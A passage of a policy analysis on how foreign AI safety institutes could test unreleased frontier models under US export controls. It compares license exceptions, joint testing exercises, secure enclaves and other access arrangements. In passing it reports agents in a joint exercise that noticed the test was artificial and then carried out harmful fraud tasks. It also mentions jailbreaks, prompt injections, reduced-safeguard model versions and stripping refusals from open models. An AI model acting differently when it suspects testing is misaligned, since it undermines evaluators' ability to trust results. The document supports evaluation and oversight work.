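| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, its European counterpart | Goods and software for nuclear safeguards, which inspectors can take to any country | No mention of technology, no items on the Very Sensitive List, and no restricted encryption items |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Goods and software for inspections, and technology that inspectors learn during training or at a site | No samples collected in the United States, and strict protection of business information |
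| Agencies of cooperating governments | Most items for official use inside a cooperating country | No items on the Very Sensitive List, restricted encryption items or cybersecurity items |

The nuclear provision would be a poor template for sharing weights. If weights are technology, as BIS treated them in 2025, the provision would not cover them even if it named an AI agency.

The chemical provision is much closer to what an AI agency would need, because it deals directly with knowledge. It covers technology that foreign inspectors see at an American site or hear about in conversation, as well as their later use abroad of experience they gained in the United States.

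The cooperating governments are those of Singapore, Taiwan and a group of countries that mostly belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The British, French and Japanese institutes could use the exception, but Kenya's could not. An international body qualifies only if all its members are cooperating governments, and BIS names the United Nations and the World Bank as bodies that do not qualify. The agency in Vienna would therefore not qualify if Kenya, Brazil or China joined it. Hiring a Kenyan would not disqualify it, because this test applies to the agency's members, not its staff.

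Another part of GOV could be more useful because it allows exports that support a US government programme with an international organisation. The programme must be authorised by law, and the president must be able to control it by other means. A developer using this route needs a contract with a US agency and written authorisation that names the items and recipients. The developer cannot send items controlled because of their use in chemical or biological weapons. If Congress authorised American participation in a testing agency, this provision might cover some transfers without a new exception.

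None of this would give much protection against an order like the one in June. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* explains that license exceptions mainly remove requirements that come from the control list. Section 744.22 instead concerns who might use the item, and it preserves only the part of GOV for exports made by, or sent to, US government agencies. The developer therefore could not give the testing agency access, but CAISI might be able to if it did so as part of an official programme and was not just forwarding the model as a convenience to the developer. Even this route is uncertain, because Lutnick also relied directly on the Export Control Reform Act and demanded an individual license.

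### What an AI exception would need

The nuclear and chemical exceptions support inspection systems that governments had already agreed to by treaty. The United States had promised to admit chemical inspectors, for example, so it needed an export rule that let them do their work. The exceptions also cover narrow tasks. The IAEA may use what it receives for "official international safeguards use", and the OPCW for the inspections described in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both organisations have confidentiality duties, and the OPCW's exception depends on business information being protected.

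There is no comparable treaty for frontier AI. A nuclear inspector can also check that uranium is where a government says it is without learning how to build a bomb, while an AI evaluator often has to get the model to produce the dangerous answer. The chemical and nuclear exceptions are therefore useful models for legal drafting, but weaker evidence that the US government would accept the same risk with AI.

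An AI exception would have to name the agency and its founding agreement, and define the tests. A definition such as "measuring whether an unreleased model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities" would be specific enough to exclude using the model to train another one or to attack a network. The exception would also need separate conditions for results, remote access, versions with reduced safeguards, and weights, including when the agency must delete what it holds.

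Remote access needs especially careful wording, because if the exception listed it without comment, BIS could later cite the listing as proof that remote use is an export. The drafters could avoid this by stating that the exception applies only to the extent that a license would otherwise be required.

Reporting to member governments would be just as difficult. The agency might lawfully hold the toxin transcript in Vienna and still need a license to send it to all its members. The exception would have to specify which findings every member receives and which stay with the agency. It would also have to specify whether it still applies after the Commerce Department issues an is-informed letter, since otherwise the department could suddenly end the agency's access. Even with the exception in place, the developer could refuse to take part.

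### Staff from rival states

One objection to a wide exception is that it would spread dangerous capabilities through staff from rival states. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a similar fear about foreign military intelligence in his June letter. An evaluator who learns a reliable jailbreak can describe it to an intelligence service without stealing a file, and the testing agency has no way to take the knowledge back.

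Vetting would reduce this risk, and section 734.20 offers a model. But an employer that relies on its own screening must keep the records for at least five years and show them to BIS on request. International organisations usually have legal immunity for their archives, and other members may not want one government to inspect staff files. Screening is also better at finding known ties to a government than at identifying someone an intelligence service recruits later.

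The agency could instead limit the most sensitive work by nationality. GOV already bars nationals of a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, from certain powerful computers unless BIS agrees. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a state reject a proposed inspector. In the example, the agency could keep the Chinese evaluator out of the reduced-safeguard tests and still have nine people to run them.

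However, China would then have less reason to trust the findings or to let the agency test unreleased Chinese models, and it could demand that the agency exclude Americans from those tests. Nationality is also an imperfect guide to loyalty. The EAR ordinarily treats a person who acquires a new citizenship as a national of the new country, even if they keep all their old contacts.

Controlled premises would protect the weights better than either of these measures. Evaluators could work in a secure room run by the developer or CAISI, without their own devices, and take out only notes that someone had checked. Similarly, the chemical exception lets inspectors see a site but does not let them export samples from the United States. The agency would lose some independence, since its hosts would control the equipment and could delay or censor the notes. It would also still need an exemption from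 an order like the one in June, which applied to foreign persons wherever they were.

These precautions would make it reasonable to give the whole staff test scores and remote access to a safeguarded model. They are less convincing for a version with reduced safeguards, because what evaluators learn from it can itself be dangerous. The agency might have to let a small vetted group see the transcripts from testing that version and give everyone else only the conclusions. Some of the agency's evaluators would then be unable to check its most serious findings.

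## Ways to test without handing the model on

An evaluator can learn something about a model without receiving a copy of it, and sometimes without using it. The evaluator might send questions to someone with access, visit the place where the model runs, or load encrypted questions onto a machine that neither side can look inside. The most important criterion for these methods is whether a foreign evaluator could use them to find a dangerous ability before the model's release. Separate agreements between each institute and the developer are best for that purpose, but in 2026 they were also the easiest arrangement for the US government to interrupt.

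### Parallel testing

In parallel testing, each institute gets access from the developer and runs its own tests, so only the conclusions need to cross a border. The American and British institutes did this for their 2024 joint reports. In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview under its own arrangement with Anthropic. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, the institute published its evaluation within a week, warning that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. Other governments could read this warning without relying on Anthropic's claims or classified American assessments.

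Giving each institute its own access requires the developer to trust all of them, but it lets the institutes test the model without relying on one another's work. If two teams with different questions find the same weakness, it is probably real. An institute can also follow up a strange answer the same afternoon, which helps greatly when nobody knows in advance what the model can do.

However, every institute needs its own contract, its own accounts and help from the developer's staff. The International Network would need ten of each, and there would be ten places from which something could leak. Few members besides the American and British institutes are known to have such an agreement for unreleased models. A developer can also drop one institute while the others continue testing, as happened to UK AISI with Mythos 5.1.

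### The Network's joint exercises

Results from parallel tests are hard to compare if the institutes use different testing methods. The Network has run three joint exercises since 2024, mainly to learn how much the method affects the results.

| Exercise | Who ran or led it | Models | Subject | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The US, the UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B (open weights) | Maths, reading comprehension and ability in 14 languages | Small differences in method changed scores by five points or more. |
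| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK | Two open-weight models | Following safety rules in different languages | Prompt injections (hostile instructions slipped into a model's input) were the weakest area. |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | One closed model and one open-weight model | AI agents in nine languages | The agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. |
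| July 2025, cybersecurity | The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia | Two open-weight models | Public hacking challenges | Faults in the test machines affected 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed. |

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the three teams met weekly to compare findings. They could trace a disagreement over maths scores to how each team's code read the answers and to limits on how much the model could write, but only because they had shared their code and logs. On the reading test, the American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100 and the British team at 73.3. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions.

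*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) does not list the United States among the participants in the second exercise, and the United States did not take part in the third. It stayed active in the Network in other ways, and NIST reports that CAISI hosted members in San Diego in December 2025.

The third exercise is the largest so far, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. For the work on fraud and data leaks, Singapore's institute gave each agent 156 tasks per language, such as making up an identity and using it to apply for a social security number. The tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real harm. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the larger, closed model was safer than the smaller one in every language. However, their pass rate does not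 measure danger alone, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request. A few agents noticed that the situation was artificial, and some of them then carried out the harmful task with a warning not to do it in real life.

None of the three exercises appears to have used an unreleased model. Meta had already published Llama 3.1, and the reports on the third exercise describe its anonymous models only as having open or closed weights. Since the aim was to improve methods, a public model worked just as well. But the Network has not publicly shown that its members can test an unreleased frontier model together. No later exercise appears to be public.

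### What the best-practice document provides

The guidance that NAAIMES completed in July 2026 is written for outside evaluators who already have a model to test and who use existing tests. It does not cover how an evaluator gets access to a model.

It also says that evaluators comparing results should always grade answers the same way, with the same criteria and graders. They have more freedom in how they get the answers. To find out whether one prompt works better than another, they should hold everything else constant. To find out the most a model can do, they may adapt the prompts to it, because instructions that suit one model can make another look weak.

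The Network also wants evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, code and all settings, including whether safeguards were on. These records would help two institutes with different scores find out why. If CAISI had tested a reduced-safeguard version and the French institute the public one, they could see from the records that their scores measured different things.

Another recommended check is for evaluators to compare a small sample of their results with the developer's published scores, in case the model they have been given is running badly. This is harder before release, because an unreleased model usually has no published scores and evaluators would need the developer's private ones. The AI Security Institute says the Network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

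### Sending the test to the model

An institute without access to a model can write a test, send it to CAISI, UK AISI or the developer to run, and receive the scores or transcripts.

The third joint exercise worked partly like this. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks and the simulated tools for them, and France's contributed tasks from an existing set. Singapore's institute ran the tasks and sent the results to the other members, whose staff graded the answers in their own languages. The same division of labour could work with an unreleased model if the developer agreed. It would also suit short testing periods, because the French institute could prepare its questions months before the model existed.

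The sender has to trust the host to use the right model and to make a real effort to get good results from it. The gap between the American and British reading scores shows how much that effort can matter. A host that used basic prompts could honestly report a low score for a model that would have done much better with careful ones.

The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in every 50 attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once is:

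With 10 attempts: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

With 100 attempts: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A busy host that stopped after ten attempts would miss the answer about four times out of five. The sender should therefore specify the number of attempts and ask for the logs.

Automatic scores may also be wrong. In the third exercise, two AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and on average they disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases. They usually erred by being too lenient, and Seah and colleagues found the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If CAISI ran the Kenyan tasks and returned only an automatic score, CAISI could miss harmful behaviour that a Kiswahili speaker would have noticed. The Kenyan institute would need the transcripts to check for this, and transcripts are more likely than a score to contain the developer's confidential information or controlled technology.

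If the developer runs the test, the questions may also end up in its next model's training data, deliberately or by accident. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks can themselves be dangerous. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute suggests that evaluators could share such material with vetted recipients who need it, and considers the Network's members well suited to keeping test questions private. CAISI would therefore be a better host than the developer, although the sender might still need permission under its own country's export law.

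Even with a careful host, a fixed list of questions finds mainly what its writers thought to look for. The Network's guidance on refining prompts could help a little. It recommends splitting a test into a few questions for early experiments, a larger set (typically 70–80%) for improving the prompts, and a separate set (20–30%) for the final score. The French institute could hold back the final set until CAISI had settled on its prompts. CAISI could then work hard to draw out the model's abilities without tailoring its prompts to the scored questions. But if an unexpected ability appeared, the French evaluators would have to write new questions and wait for CAISI to run them.

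### Testing on site

Foreign evaluators can instead travel to a secure room run by the developer or a host institute and test the model there. In principle this allows the deepest access, because the visitors can study the model's internal activity while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

This protects the developer much better than the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) makes this criticism of proposals for deeper outside access, including the technical, physical and legal measures that Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024. Those measures keep the model on the developer's machines, so the developer may be able to see the evaluator's questions. Visiting evaluators also have to trust that the equipment is showing them the real model, and the developer has to trust them not to pass on what they remember.

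Testing at the host institute's premises is a reasonable compromise. A French evaluator could sit with the British team in London, and the developer would not necessarily know which questions came from France. The developer would still have to agree to the visit, and an evaluator who needed three weeks for security clearance would miss a one-week test. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) lists secure facilities among the requirements that make outside research difficult to scale. The arrangement could work for a few visitors, but not for regular tests by ten institutes.

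### Software that hides both the model and the questions

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts. The company that owns the computer cannot read what is inside. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, so that people elsewhere can check that nobody has swapped the program. Two parties that do not trust each other can use an enclave to run a test together:

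1. The developer supplies a mock version of the model, if necessary, so that the evaluator can prepare its code.
2. One party starts the enclave, and both check the fingerprint of its software.
3. The developer uploads the weights in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with its questions.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, but the hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
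5. When both have approved the code, the enclave runs it and releases the result to whichever party they have agreed on.

OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software for this, tried an early version with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a small experiment with a method whose practicality was still unproven. The test used GPT-2, an old public model, and questions from a public biology dataset. It took less than two hours once everything was in place. Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions. The experiment showed that the procedure worked, but because the model and questions were already public, it could not show whether either side would trust the procedure with something valuable.

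Google DeepMind (2026) announced a more serious trial in August. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google put a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with questions from the benchmark group MLCommons that no model had ever been exposed to. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them. In a separate test, Singapore's institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

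Both tests ran, so a foreign government institute has now tested an American company's closed model without receiving the weights or revealing its questions. Trask and colleagues published no scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was a small model that the public had been using since 2025. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would uncover a dangerous ability in a new frontier model.

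The trial also made the evaluators rely on Google more than an enclave is meant to require. Breaking into an enclave would normally require the cloud company and the chip manufacturer to work together. In this trial, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, and a Google service signed and verified the fingerprint. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of it. An institute could reduce the problem by using another company's computers and checking the fingerprint independently.

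Size is another obstacle. The H100 used in the trial has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes:

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5

Holding the weights alone would take at least 13 such chips, linked by encrypted connections. Trask and colleagues list this as a next step. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger bottleneck than computing power, which is a problem for an evaluator who has only a week. An evaluator who wanted to follow up an odd answer with new code would also need a new approval.

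An evaluator who cannot see the weights cannot easily tell whether the model being tested is the one the developer is about to release. The developer could load a weaker version by mistake or on purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove which model was tested while keeping the model's details secret. More simply, the developer could give the evaluator a fingerprint of the weights, which an auditor could later compare with the released model.

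Enclaves also leave the developer in charge. In the deployments that Beers and Toner studied, the owner of the system could reject any question. They suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research. Without such a law, a developer can refuse to let the French institute test its model.

### Using models that are already public

Testing open-weight models requires the least cooperation. An institute in any country can download one, remove its refusals, retrain it and study it for as long as it likes. Nobody else sees the test questions, and the evaluator only has to trust its own computers. This is a good way to train staff and to find faults in a test before using it on a more important model.

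It is a much weaker way to learn about closed frontier models. In American and British tests, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got only about 60% as far through a simulated cyberattack as the best American models. An institute that had tested only Kimi K3 would have underestimated what attackers could do with an American model whose safeguards had failed.

Open-weight developers sometimes offer a model through an API before they publish the weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. Foreign institutes can then test the model while the developer can still delay publication. A warning at this stage is particularly valuable because the developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

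Foreign evaluators can also test a closed model that is already on sale, usually with the safeguards on. They may still find a jailbreak that the developer can fix, but the public will already have access to any dangerous ability the model has.

### What would have worked in June and September

The table compares how a foreign evaluator would have fared under the June license order for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and under the informal request, reported in September, to let American officials test new models first. The September entries assume that the developer complied.

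| Arrangement | Could it reveal a dangerous ability before release? | Under the June order | Under the September request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel testing | Yes, with enough time and a reduced-safeguard version | Only with a license | Only after the American tests |
| Sending a test to CAISI | Yes, if the questions covered that ability | Possibly | Probably, if CAISI agreed |
| Sending a test to the developer | The same, but with less independence | Doubtful | Possibly, though the developer would probably ask Washington first |
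| Visiting the model | Yes, if the visitors had enough time | Only with a license | Probably only after the American tests |
| Using a secure enclave | Yes, for tests prepared in advance | Probably only with a license | Probably only after the American tests |
| Testing an open-weight model | Not in a closed model | Yes | Yes |
| Testing a released American model | No, because it is already public | Not Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Yes, in the public version |

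The enclave stops a foreign evaluator from seeing the weights, but this protection helps less than it might seem to, because the June order also covered people who only sent prompts.

Sending a test to CAISI was the option most likely to work in June, because CAISI kept its access. UK AISI could have sent CAISI the jailbreak that had worked on the old safeguards, and CAISI could have told it, yes or no, whether the jailbreak still worked on the new ones. The Canadian institute considers members of the Network suitable recipients for this kind of information if the transfer is secure. There is no public evidence that UK AISI and CAISI did this.

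The arrangement would have carried some legal risk, because the Commerce Department might have treated the British team as an indirect user of the model. CAISI could have reduced this risk by adopting the method as part of its own testing and deciding itself what to run. It would also have had to check whether the developer's confidentiality terms allowed it to report the answer.

By September, UK AISI could have asked CAISI to include British questions in the American review of a new model. Both governments might then have had an answer before the launch without the model going to London. However, the confidentiality requirements in the June executive order could have prevented CAISI from sending the answer to UK AISI. CAISI would also have had to use part of a review limited to 30 days for another country's questions, and its published agreements do not commit it to do so.
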